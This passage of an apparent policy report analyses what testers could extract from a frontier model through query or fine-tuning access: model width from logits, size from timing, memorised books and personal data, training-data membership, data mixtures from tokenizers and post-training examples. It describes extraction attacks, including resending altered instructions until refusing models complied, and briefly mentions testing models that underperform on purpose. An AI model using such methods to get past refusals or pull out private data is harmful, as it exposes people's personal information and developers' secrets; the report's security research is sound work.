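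Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs without logit bias. Ellis and colleagues partly got around this with NightVision, an attack that needs only the logprob of the token the model produces. They send 20,000 prompts, each a string of five odd characters from a mixture of scripts. Such strings have no obvious continuation, so the model spreads its probabilities widely, and a temperature of 2 spreads them further. After up to a million replies to each prompt, many tokens have appeared at least once under most of the prompts. They keep the prompts and tokens that overlap, put their logprobs in a table and look for the drop.

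The drop is harder to find in this table because it is gradual. On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12, but off by about half or more for the hardest ones. The experiments did not include a closed commercial model.

NightVision is also very expensive. According to Ellis and colleagues, it typically requires about 400 billion tokens, at 12 to 190 times the cost of the earlier attack. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) lists a May 2025 input price of $0.40 per million tokens for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. At that price, 400 billion tokens would cost about $160,000, and querying a frontier model would cost far more. A government could afford the attack but would struggle to hide it. At about 40 tokens per request, the attack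 takes 10 billion requests, or more than 8,000 a second over a two-week test, all asking the model to continue gibberish.

### How a test could reopen the leak

A host developer might give testers more access than it gives customers, and if that included complete logits, the attack would take little extra work. The model produces a list of logits for each token it writes, and an attacker needs only slightly more lists than the model's hidden dimension. For a model as wide as LLaMA 65B, that is about 9,000 tokens if the attacker collects some extra, as Finlayson and colleagues did. A single hacking attempt in which the model wrote 50,000 tokens of new text could therefore supply enough. If the hidden vectors in one attempt were too similar, the testers could combine several attempts. They would not need to send any suspicious prompts, because they could use the logits they had saved for the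 evaluation.

Logprobs for text that the testers supply reveal less, because each token comes with only one number. But the testers choose the tokens, so they would not need logit bias. They could request logprobs for the same 8,200 tokens after each of 8,200 different prompts and fill in a complete table. That takes about 67 million scores, or 55 a second for two weeks if each score needs its own request. An evaluation that scores a few thousand written-out attacks needs far fewer, and the repeated requests for the same tokens would be easy to spot in the logs.

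The developer could also add noise to the numbers it returns. Independent random noise is a poor defence because an attacker can repeat a prompt and average the results. In Boyle and colleagues' experiments, it began to fail after about 40 repetitions. They propose noise that depends on the model's hidden vector and a secret key. A repeated prompt then always gets the same noise, so averaging doesn't help. The noise still varies between prompts, which masks the drop in the singular values. Their preferred version first stretches the logits so that the noise rarely changes their order. They report that it withstood every attack they tried and kept output quality high.

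A tester who wants to know whether the model would write a working attack once in 10,000 tries or once in 100,000 needs accurate token probabilities as well as their order, and a small error at each token can add up over a long text. The developer would have to show that such estimates remain usable with the noise added, or calculate them itself from the logits without noise and report only the totals.

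Another defence is to give the attacker a false answer. Carlini and colleagues added artificial columns to GPT-2 Small's final layer, so that the model's hidden dimension appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768.

### Judging size by speed, price and knowledge

An attacker can estimate a model's size without seeing any logits. Before it writes its first token, a model has to read the prompt, and each layer compares every token with the others. For long prompts, Ellis and colleagues approximate the response time T as

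T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the hidden dimension. They measure β and α on open models, time the target's responses to prompts of different lengths and solve for L. The width and the number of layers together then give a rough parameter count. This takes only about 10 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what the width requires.

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 50% on average, given an accurate width. For smaller models, the error often exceeded 100%. A commercial service would be harder to measure because β depends on its chips and software. If the service runs on hardware twice as fast as the attacker assumes, the model will seem to have half as many layers as it has. Ellis and colleagues say they have not tested the timing method across varied serving environments, or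 on deployed mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

Response times can also reveal a model's type of architecture. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how services store their work on earlier prompts to answer similar ones faster. The pattern of fast responses gave evidence that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, is a decoder-only Transformer. In this design, each token's computation depends only on the text before it. OpenAI had not disclosed that the model used this design.

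Price is a worse guide to a model's size. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares the prices of hosted open-weight models with their known sizes and finds that neither the total number of parameters nor the number used per token reliably explains the price. Providers also consider capacity, competitors and the developer's official price when they set prices.

Two recent methods use what a model knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates a model's parameter count by asking it 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them in its weights, and a larger model can store more. Among 93 open-weight models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li uses this relationship to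 estimate from their scores that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion.

These estimates have very wide ranges, from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion for Fable 5. A model's caution in answering also distorts the estimates. Li's estimate falls from about 1.3 trillion for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8, which Li attributes to the later model declining to answer more often.

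Nikolić instead estimates a lower bound on a model's size from how well it predicts the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which every large model has probably seen many times. The bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, and Nikolić also calculated bounds for 21 closed models.

Testers could easily include questions like these in an evaluation, and a host developer would find it hard to object to a test of factual knowledge. But if the model is on sale, a rival can ask the same questions without test access.

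Wrong answers can also show whether two models are related. If both make up the same false answer to an obscure question, one is probably derived from the other. Li compared successive releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series this way and concluded that each was substantially retrained rather than lightly adjusted from its predecessor. A rival's testers could make the same comparison between an unreleased model and the version on sale, and learn something about how the host developer works.

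### Could enough answers add up to the weights?

Counting bits shows how far a set of text answers falls short of a frontier model. Assume that the model has 1 trillion weights, which is within the range of Li's estimates for leading closed models, and that the developer stores each in 4 bits. Carlini and colleagues give 4 or 8 bits as typical for large production models. The file of weights then contains

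10¹² × 4 = 4 trillion bits

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. Even if every token carried that much new information about the weights, the attacker would need

4 × 10¹² / 16.6 ≈ 240 billion tokens

The illustrative test in the previous section would produce 250 million tokens, about a thousandth of that. Real text carries much less information because most words are predictable. A rival with a good model of its own can guess most of the next tokens, and it learns nothing new from the ones it guesses correctly. If each token carried one bit of new information on average, a complete copy would take 4 trillion tokens, or 16,000 such tests.

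The weights might contain less information than their file size suggests, because a trained network has redundant parts. Li cites research estimating that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Using 2 bits instead of 4 would halve the requirement, but it would still be thousands of times larger than the test.

The argument is weaker against the campaigns that Anthropic alleges. If the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, as Interconnects assumed for the earlier campaigns, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That is more than the 240-billion-token minimum and close to the more realistic figure.

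It fails completely if the attacker receives full logits. With a hidden dimension of 8,192 and 16 bits of precision, each list of logits could carry about 131,000 bits. The logits for about 30 million tokens would then hold as many bits as the weights, and the illustrative test produces eight times that many tokens.

Whether the host developer returns only text or full logits, the testers would still lack a method for recovering the weights. Even with as many bits as the weights contain, they would have to work backwards from the outputs through dozens of layers, and no published attack on a production language model has got past the last layer. If the developer returns only text, the testers also couldn't collect enough bits. If it returns full logits, its protection depends on nobody finding a method, even years later, because the testers could save the logits.

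### What is a model's width worth?

Knowing a model's hidden dimension, or width, would help a competitor very little. Finlayson and colleagues point out that it doesn't allow anyone to improve their own model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer either. Engineers choose from a short list of widths. Nearly all models use multiples of 128, so NightVision rounds its estimates to them, and there are only 225 between 4,096 and 32,768. Chinese laboratories also publish strong open-weight models of their own, so they already know widths that work.

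The width is more useful as a clue to size. Most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo has a similar number of active parameters. They added that a mixture-of-experts model could have many more in total. A frontier model may well use this design, in which case its width would be weak evidence of its full size.

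A reliable figure for size would interest a rival more. Nikolić notes that without one, outsiders can't tell whether a model performs better because of new methods, better data or just more parameters. If a rival learned that the host developer's new model was no larger than the old one, it would have reason to invest in data and training methods instead of a bigger model. Size also determines much of the computing power needed to run a model, so a government could use it to estimate how many users the host developer's chips can serve. But the available estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or three, which is too imprecise to show small differences between models.

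Carlini and colleagues suggest that knowing a model's final layer might improve other attacks on the same model, though they did not test this. For a model used in hospitals or government offices, that possibility would matter more than the loss of a trade secret.

Honest testers could use the same measurements to check whether a developer is selling the version they evaluated. The set of logits a model can produce works as a signature, and Finlayson and colleagues found that it differed even between neighbouring training checkpoints of one small model. A tester could record the signature during an evaluation and compare it with that of the version on sale. If the logits had changed but the signature had not, the developer had probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A completely new signature would point to full retraining. A host developer that withholds logits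 to protect its architecture also prevents this check.

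## What can queries reveal about a model's training data?

A developer's training data may be worth more to a rival than the width of its model. Most of that data goes into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from the web, books and code. Post-training uses much smaller sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions, reason and refuse some requests. Testers might want to answer four questions, each of which needs its own method: whether the model can reproduce a particular passage, whether a particular document was in the data, how much of the data was code or Chinese text, and which examples the developer used in post-training.

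### Getting a model to recite

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. A failed extraction attempt therefore doesn't show that the model never memorised the passage.

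A match between a model's output and a known text proves that the text was in the training data only if the match is too long to be a coincidence. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose this threshold in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* after comparing large training sets with news articles written later. Leaving aside direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

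The first large demonstration used GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used it to generate many texts, some prompted with snippets of web pages. They looked for texts to which GPT-2 assigned a high probability but which a smaller model or a file-compression program could not easily predict. This comparison helps separate memorised text, such as a stranger's phone number, from common phrases that all of them can predict. The researchers checked 1,800 candidates through web searches, and OpenAI compared them with the training data. These checks confirmed that 604, about a third, were memorised.

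Many of the memorised passages were news stories, software licences or log files. But 46 passages that weren't news named individuals, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. Some of the memorised text came from a single web page, usually one that repeated it. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every web address that occurred at least 33 times on one such page, while the smallest version reproduced none from the same prompt. Larger models memorise more, so the problem has grown as developers have increased the size of their models.

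Nasr and colleagues then tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the closed model behind ChatGPT at the time. In its normal chat style, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to a 50-token passage that also appeared in nine terabytes of public web data. The researchers then found a repetitive instruction that made the model produce text resembling web pages instead. For $200, they collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they examined, 16.9% contained memorised personal information. They warned OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. The instruction did not work on any of the other commercial models they tried.

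The 0.02% figure gives a rough idea of how much memorised text could leak during a test when nobody is trying to extract it. At that rate, 50,000 of the 250 million tokens in the illustrative evaluation would belong to memorised passages, enough for at most 1,000 passages of 50 tokens. A newer model doing hacking tasks could have a very different rate, and much of what it repeated would probably be standard text such as licences.

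### Whole books from commercial models

More recent work recovered much longer texts. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation roughly matched the real text, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the model reached the end or the budget ran out. They supplied no further text from the book, so the model could not copy the rest from their prompts.

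Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter book. The costs cover only the requests to continue.

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Requests to continue | Cost | Share of the book recovered |
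|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training data ended. All four models failed at the first step with it, as expected if the method detects memorisation rather than good guessing.

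The table doesn't show which model memorised most, because the researchers used different settings for each one. The test was also unusually favourable for extraction, since they mostly chose books that an open-weight Llama model was already known to have memorised. Even so, most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 50 books and 17 open-weight models found that some of the models had memorised entire books almost word for word. Cooper disputes the paper's own findings on fine-tuning.

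GPT-4.1's refusals hid some of the text it had memorised. It stopped reproducing the book at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text by restarting from the first sentence of each chapter and repeating refused requests. A tester whose account has the safeguards off might not face those refusals. The host developer could still leave a separate copyright filter running, since it would have little effect on tests of whether the model can, for example, break into a hospital's network.

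The number of queries would hardly limit a tester. The 480 requests to Claude returned up to 250 tokens each, or at most 120,000 in total, which is less than 0.05% of the illustrative evaluation. Such requests would stand out, though, because few tests of hacking skill ask a model to continue the text of a novel.

### Was this document in the data?

Sometimes a rival would want to know only whether the developer used a document, even if the model can't recite it. Researchers call this membership inference. The simplest test relies on a model's tendency to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the tester computes the average logprob

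s(x) = (1/n) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and concludes that the document was in the data if s(x) is above some threshold. This requires logprobs for text the tester supplies.

The test can miss documents that were in the training data, and it can flag documents that were not. The true positive rate is the share of training documents it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other documents it flags. A lower threshold raises both. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen outside document. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

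Some early studies reported an AUC of around 0.8. But *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that the training documents in such studies were often older than the outside documents, so a test could succeed by detecting the difference in period. Duan and colleagues instead drew both groups from the same collection, which had a public split into training and test data. They tried five tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Except on computer code, no test had an AUC above 0.6.

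One reason is that developers train on enormous datasets and usually show the model each document about once, which leaves only a faint trace. Another is that documents outside the training data are rarely entirely new. In Duan and colleagues' sample of Wikipedia articles that were not in the training data, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared in that data. For code, the figure was 76.9%. The tests also made the opposite mistake when the researchers changed a few words in a real training document, confidently classifying it as absent from the training data although most people would say the model had trained on its content.

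Those tests were fairly simple, so a stronger one might have worked much better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues examined this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by training more than 4,000 models. They trained each model on a random half of a web dataset, so every document was in the training data of some models but not others. For each attack, they used 128 of these models as references and checked whether the target model's score for a document was closer to the scores of models trained on it or those of models that weren't.

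Even this test stayed below an AUC of 0.7 under realistic training conditions, scoring 0.699 on a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 on the largest, which had about a billion. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. A rival could not easily run such a test on a closed frontier model, because it would have to train dozens of similar models without knowing the target's architecture, training method or data.

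A test for training documents can have an AUC of 0.7 and still be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose the scores of training documents and outside documents follow two bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test would catch about 6% of the training documents. If a rival checked 10,000 documents, 1,000 of which were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 57 and wrongly flag 90.

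The rival could do better by testing for a whole archive. Averaging the scores of thousands of articles from one newspaper would cancel much of the noise. But the rival would need similar articles that the developer certainly didn't use for comparison, and any difference in date or subject between the two sets could produce the same false success that Duan and colleagues found in earlier studies.

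Successful extraction is much stronger evidence, since a model that writes out a long, distinctive passage must have been trained on it in some form. The result does not identify the source, because the developer may have collected the text from a quotation or a pirated copy on another website. Failed extraction is only weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the documents they could extract and those that their membership test identified.

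### What a tokenizer gives away

A rival planning its own data collection would care more about the proportions of different kinds of training data than about single documents. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked out these proportions from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it.

Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single bytes, which for English are letters, spaces and punctuation marks. A program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token and counts again. It repeats this tens of thousands of times and saves the merges in an ordered list, which records the most common pair at each step.

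Suppose a developer builds a tokenizer from English text and Python code. The table gives made-up counts for three pairs per 1,000 characters.

| Pair | English text | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 0 | 50 |
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 10 |
| "s" and "e" | 14 | 24 |

Let c be the unknown share of code. If the first merge joins two spaces, that pair must have been more common than "th", so

50c ≥ 30(1 − c) + 10c

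which means that c is at least 43%. If the second merge is "th", that pair must have beaten "se":

30(1 − c) + 10c ≥ 14(1 − c) + 24c

This puts c at no more than 53%. Two entries are enough to show that roughly half of this developer's sample was code.

A real list has tens of thousands of entries, and each one gives an inequality for every pair that was not chosen. Hayase and colleagues count the pairs in their own samples of each language and type of text. Because those samples differ from the developer's, no set of proportions satisfies every inequality, so they use a program to find the set that violates them least. On tokenizers built from known mixtures of 112 languages, the average squared error was thousands of times smaller than that of random guessing. English books, web pages and academic papers were harder to tell apart because they share most of their vocabulary.

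Hayase and colleagues' estimates for commercial models include details that developers had not disclosed. They estimate that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on text that was 99% English, which fits what OpenAI had said about the model's data. For GPT-3.5's tokenizer, they estimate that 63% of the text was code and about 3% was in languages other than English. For GPT-4o's, they estimate that 39% was in languages other than English. The tokenizer that Anthropic used for its first two generations of Claude appears to have been trained on text that was 57.5% code.

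To estimate these proportions, a tester needs the tokenizer's ordered list of merges. Many companies publish this list even for closed models so that customers can estimate their costs, and a rival can then get it without a test account. Anthropic kept the tokenizer for Claude 3 closed. If a service with a closed tokenizer returned logprobs for each token, testers would see how it splits their text, but they would not directly see the order in which the merges were learned. When Hayase and colleagues tried to estimate the proportions from the vocabulary without the order, their errors were far larger.

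The estimates also describe the tokenizer's training data, which can differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first LLaMA model, but Hayase and colleagues estimate 23.1% for the tokenizer. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer contains GPT-3.5's entire list of 100,000 merges, so only the 27,744 merges that Meta added provide any evidence about Meta's choices.

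Extracted passages give a rougher picture of the sources. Nasr and colleagues compared gpt-3.5-turbo's output with four public web datasets and found surprisingly few matches in one of them. They took this as a sign that OpenAI's data more closely resembled the other three. A competitor would learn little from that, because these datasets overlap and anyone can download them.

### The examples used after pre-training

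A rival would probably most like to have the post-training examples, which developers choose or write to improve particular skills, such as mathematics or work with long documents. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that models reproduce many of these examples.

Their method uses the markers that separate the user's words from the model's in a chat. Developers normally introduce these markers only in post-training. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model writes a question and often an answer, and this text resembles its post-training data. The researchers prompted OLMo 2 this way a million times. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers published the 939,000 examples from the first stage of its post-training.

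Searches for exact or nearly exact copies found almost nothing. In one case, the model reproduced a mathematics problem and its solution but changed most of the wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. The two versions were only 70% similar character by character, so the usual 90% threshold would have missed the match. Barbero and colleagues therefore used a second model that compares texts by meaning, which gave the pair a similarity of 0.986 out of 1. They conservatively estimate that comparing characters would have missed at least nine-tenths of the data they could extract. The method also recovered problems used in reinforcement learning. When they trained a base model on extracted data, it gained a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

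The attack doesn't work directly on closed models, because the company's server adds the markers and users can't control them. A host developer could accidentally remove that protection by giving testers an interface that passes raw text to the model, which some might want so they can see how the model behaves outside a chat. The testers would still have no copy of the secret examples to compare with the output, so they couldn't tell a real training example from a new one in the same style.

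This distinction may not matter for distillation. Barbero and colleagues point out that if a model repeats parts of its training data, anyone who trains a student on its output is partly training on the original data. Some of the teacher's value to the student may therefore come from examples that the host developer paid people to write. In an evaluation, the tester's own tasks would determine most of the model's output, which limits how much of the training data could leak this way.

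Testers may also try to extract the system prompt that a company uses for its customers. The model receives this text with each request, so it is not training data. A host developer can protect it by leaving it out of the test account.

Signs that the host developer had distilled another company's model would be more awkward. China's Commerce Ministry already accuses Washington of a double standard on distillation, and evidence that an American model had learned from a Chinese one would support its case. Comparing the models' wrong answers, as described in the previous section, could suggest such a link, but two models can share an error because both learned it from the same web page. A model that gives another model's name as its own is also weak evidence, because it may have learned the name from the many chatbot answers on the web.

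### What the findings would be worth

The proportions of code and languages in a model's training data could influence how a rival spends its money. Code rose from almost none of the training data for GPT-2's tokenizer to 63% for GPT-3.5's. A competitor could have inferred from this that OpenAI now considered code important, but not which code it chose, how it removed bad examples or in what order it trained the model on the rest. Recovered post-training examples would be more useful, because a rival could train on them immediately and see which skills the developer was working on.

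A novel extracted from Claude would be worth almost nothing as training data, because a rival could buy the book for less than the extraction cost. It could still hurt the host developer in court. Ahmed and colleagues note that in two American copyright cases, the judges found that the plaintiffs had offered no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. A German court, in a ruling now under appeal, held that a model's memorised copy can itself infringe copyright. A rival government that published extracted passages could give plaintiffs evidence and embarrass the company, without gaining any technical advantage.

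The model might also reproduce licensed data, such as parts of a scientific publisher's archive that the host developer had paid for. A rival with its own subscription could recognise the passages and infer that a deal existed, although the model may have learned them from copies on other websites. Knowing which archives a competitor had paid for would help a company choose what to license.

Private data is the more serious worry. The personal details in these experiments were already on the public web, but Carlini and colleagues warned that their attack would work just as well on a model trained on confidential messages. GPT-2 had also memorised pages that their owners later took down. If the host developer had trained on customers' conversations or internal documents, a foreign government's testers could find names, addresses or passwords. They could check a password by trying it, but they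 would often be unable to confirm other details, because models also invent plausible personal information.

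## What more could testers take if they may fine-tune the model?

With query access alone, testers can use the model only as the host developer built it. Fine-tuning access also lets them train a copy on examples they choose and query that copy, which may produce text that the original would not.

### What the customer sends and gets back

Each example in the customer's file pairs a prompt with the reply the model should learn to give. The developer's service may screen the file before training the copy, which the customer then queries like any other model. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and Amazon and Microsoft announced similar ones for Meta's Llama 2, according to *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023).

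The weights stay with the developer, but services commonly return a record of the loss, which falls as the copy learns to predict the example replies. They may also report the loss on a validation file, a set of examples the copy does not train on. Some let the customer query checkpoints, versions of the copy saved partway through training.

The copy is often not a complete second model. With LoRA, the shortcut mentioned earlier, the service leaves a table of weights W unchanged and learns a correction to it:

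W′ = W + BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. Their shared dimension r, called the rank, limits how many independent changes the correction can make. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, but a correction of rank 32 contains only 524,288. A developer can therefore store many customers' corrections and apply each one when that customer sends a prompt.

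### Why testers ask for it

Testers who only prompt a model can underestimate what it can do. In experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in mathematics and by Zhuo and colleagues in hacking, a little fine-tuning brought large gains in the student models, which a tester who had only prompted them would have missed. Neither experiment was a government evaluation.

Such results don't show whether the training taught the model something new or brought out what it already knew. Llama 3.1 405B is a clearer case because Meta released the weights from both before and after training it to follow instructions. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports how much of several copyrighted books each version reproduced. The base model's output matched up to 92% of a book's words, and the longest unbroken passage ran to 2,680 words. The instruction-following version matched 10.5% to 24.5%. Fine-tuning that version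 on novels by Haruki Murakami raised the share to between 49.7% and 80.3%, even though the books in the test were by other authors. All these percentages are inflated because the measure counts matches as short as five words, but the 2,680-word passage shows that the base model had memorised the text. Someone who tested only the instruction-following version, without fine-tuning it, would have missed most of that text.

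Testers also want to fine-tune the model to learn what a determined criminal could do by retraining it. This reason is strongest if the developer plans to sell fine-tuning or publish the weights. If it plans neither, a criminal would first have to steal the weights, and the tester's government would learn less from the test about the risk from ordinary customers.

Testers who suspect the model of underperforming on purpose need to know whether the uploaded examples taught the skill or revealed it. They would have to keep some tasks out of the upload and check whether a small amount of training improves the score on those tasks more than teaching plausibly could. Testers assessing misuse don't need to make this distinction, as long as a criminal could obtain similar examples.

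### Recovering personal data

Memorised training data is the leak with the most evidence. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, an American energy company whose internal emails became public after its collapse. They then asked the fine-tuned model for the addresses of other Enron correspondents. They ran a second test with people's locations from WikiText, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, and repeated both tests with Llama 2 7B on Microsoft's service. The table compares the share of correct answers after fine-tuning with the share from the better of two prompting methods.

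| Model | Information sought | Examples uploaded | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Email addresses | 10 | 0% | 69.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Locations | 10 | 0.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Email addresses | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Locations | 100 | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 had not memorized any Enron addresses because Meta had removed sources full of personal information from the model's training data. They assumed from earlier research that GPT-3.5 had been trained on the Enron emails.

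A few examples can help recover data that is not among them because similar facts depend on some of the same weights. Let g_s be the gradient of the loss on an uploaded example, meaning the direction in which a change in the weights raises that loss fastest. Let g_t be the gradient for the fact the tester wants. One small training step of size η on the example changes the loss on the target fact by about

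−η g_t · g_s

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step also makes the target more likely, even though nobody uploaded it. Chen and colleagues examined a small GPT-2 model that had learned the addresses and was then trained on other tasks. Most of its layers still represented the pairs much as before, and the last layer had changed the most. Fine-tuning on a few real pairs largely reversed that change, but fine-tuning on random strings did not.

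The 69.9% probably overstates how much the model remembered, because someone who knows that a company forms its addresses from its employees' names can guess many of them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, the largest version was trained on 30 examples and then gave the right address for 35.19% of all 10,097 people, but for only 3.71% of the 3,283 whose addresses were outside Enron. So only about 120 of the roughly 3,550 addresses it found did not follow the company's pattern. The researchers don't give this breakdown for GPT-3.5.

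Even so, 3.71% is about 20 times the 0.19% the same model scored without fine-tuning, and locations have no pattern for the model to copy. Fine-tuning seems to recover some personal data, but a tester would have trouble telling the correct answers from plausible guesses.

### Recovering articles and books

Long passages are better evidence because nobody can guess them. Cooper, one of the researchers, recounts that a later version of Nasr and colleagues' work added an experiment in which they fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public service. The fine-tuned model then reproduced parts of New York Times articles, and the researchers counted only matches of at least 50 tokens.

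*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* went further with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers again used the companies' own services, and trained each copy to expand a detailed summary of a book excerpt into a full passage in the author's style. They then gave it summaries from books that were not in the uploaded examples and collected 100 replies to each. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of a book on this task. Afterwards, the longest matches across the tested models exceeded 460 words.

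The paper's headline claim, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much weaker. Cooper objects that a five-word match can be a coincidence and that the summaries supply many of the words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single reply matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. In the paper's check with unrelated books, chance matches covered about 11% of a book on average, but this check can't measure the effect of the summaries because they described a different book. Cooper would have preferred a test on books published after the models' training.

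Most of this dispute doesn't apply to longer matches. In the most extreme cases, matching passages of more than 50 words from the fine-tuned GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. When the researchers trained on one author and tested on others, such passages covered less than 3% of a book on average.

Cooper also points out that nobody would use this method to avoid buying a book, because the fragments come out of order and writing the summaries requires a copy of the original. But a tester investigating the training data can buy the book, and one distinctive passage of 460 words is enough to show that the model trained on it. The method is less suited to finding confidential documents, since the tester would need to know roughly what they contain.

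Testers could afford this within a test. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o replies for all 81 books cost between $11,500 and $14,400, or about $140 to $180 per book. At 100 times the length of a typical book, the replies for one title would total roughly 10 million tokens, or 4% of the tokens in the illustrative evaluation.

A host developer that read the uploaded file might not notice anything wrong. In tests on *The Handmaid's Tale*, training a model on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, made it reproduce about as much of the book as training it on Murakami's. Training on machine-written stories had far less effect, although Cooper notes that two of the copies trained this way still produced matches of 64 and 90 words. If the same holds for other subjects, a tester's newly written hacking exercises would be less likely to bring out memorised text than material that was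 already in the model's training data.

A rival would learn only a limited amount about this particular developer, because the three models in the study, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had memorised largely the same passages of the same books. Proprietary records would be more revealing, but the researchers tested only published books.

### What else might the copy show?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it. It can also make a model write longer or more detailed answers. Judging from how training works, a model fine-tuned on examples that all show full working will tend to show full working in its own replies, even if the developer hides the original model's reasoning trace. That working may not match the hidden trace.

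A more capable copy also produces more successful transcripts. In the earlier illustration, a model that solved 10% of the 500 tasks left the testers with 100 usable transcripts. If fine-tuning raised the success rate to 30%, they would have 300. The extra 200 would come from tasks that the original model failed, so a rival could not have collected them through query access with the same number of attempts. But these transcripts would contain some of the testers' own knowledge, because the copy learned from their examples.

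### Reading probabilities from the loss

A service that returns only text may still reveal something about the model's probabilities through the loss it reports. The loss on a single example is usually the average logprob of the reply's tokens with the sign reversed, and before training changes any weights, it describes the original model. Suppose a tester uploads a prompt followed by a 20-token attack command, and the service reports an initial loss of 0.46 for that example. The 20 logprobs then add up to −9.2, so the original model would write exactly that command about once in 10,000 tries.

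The signal's usefulness depends on what the service reports. Rounding the loss to two decimal places leaves an uncertainty of about 10% in the probability of a 20-token command, but a factor of about 150 in either direction for a 1,000-token program. Services may also average the loss over several examples, which hides the individual values, though such averages could still help a rival test whether an entire archive was in the training data.

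The loss is a poor way to find the model's width. To fill the table of scores described earlier for a model as wide as LLaMA 65B, a tester would have to upload about 67 million one-token replies and get a separate loss value for each.

### Clues to how the service trains

In a single sentence, Carlini and colleagues suggest another leak, which they did not test. Someone who can recover a model's last layer might compare it before and after fine-tuning to infer how the developer's fine-tuning service works. If the layer stays the same, the service trains only other parts of the model.

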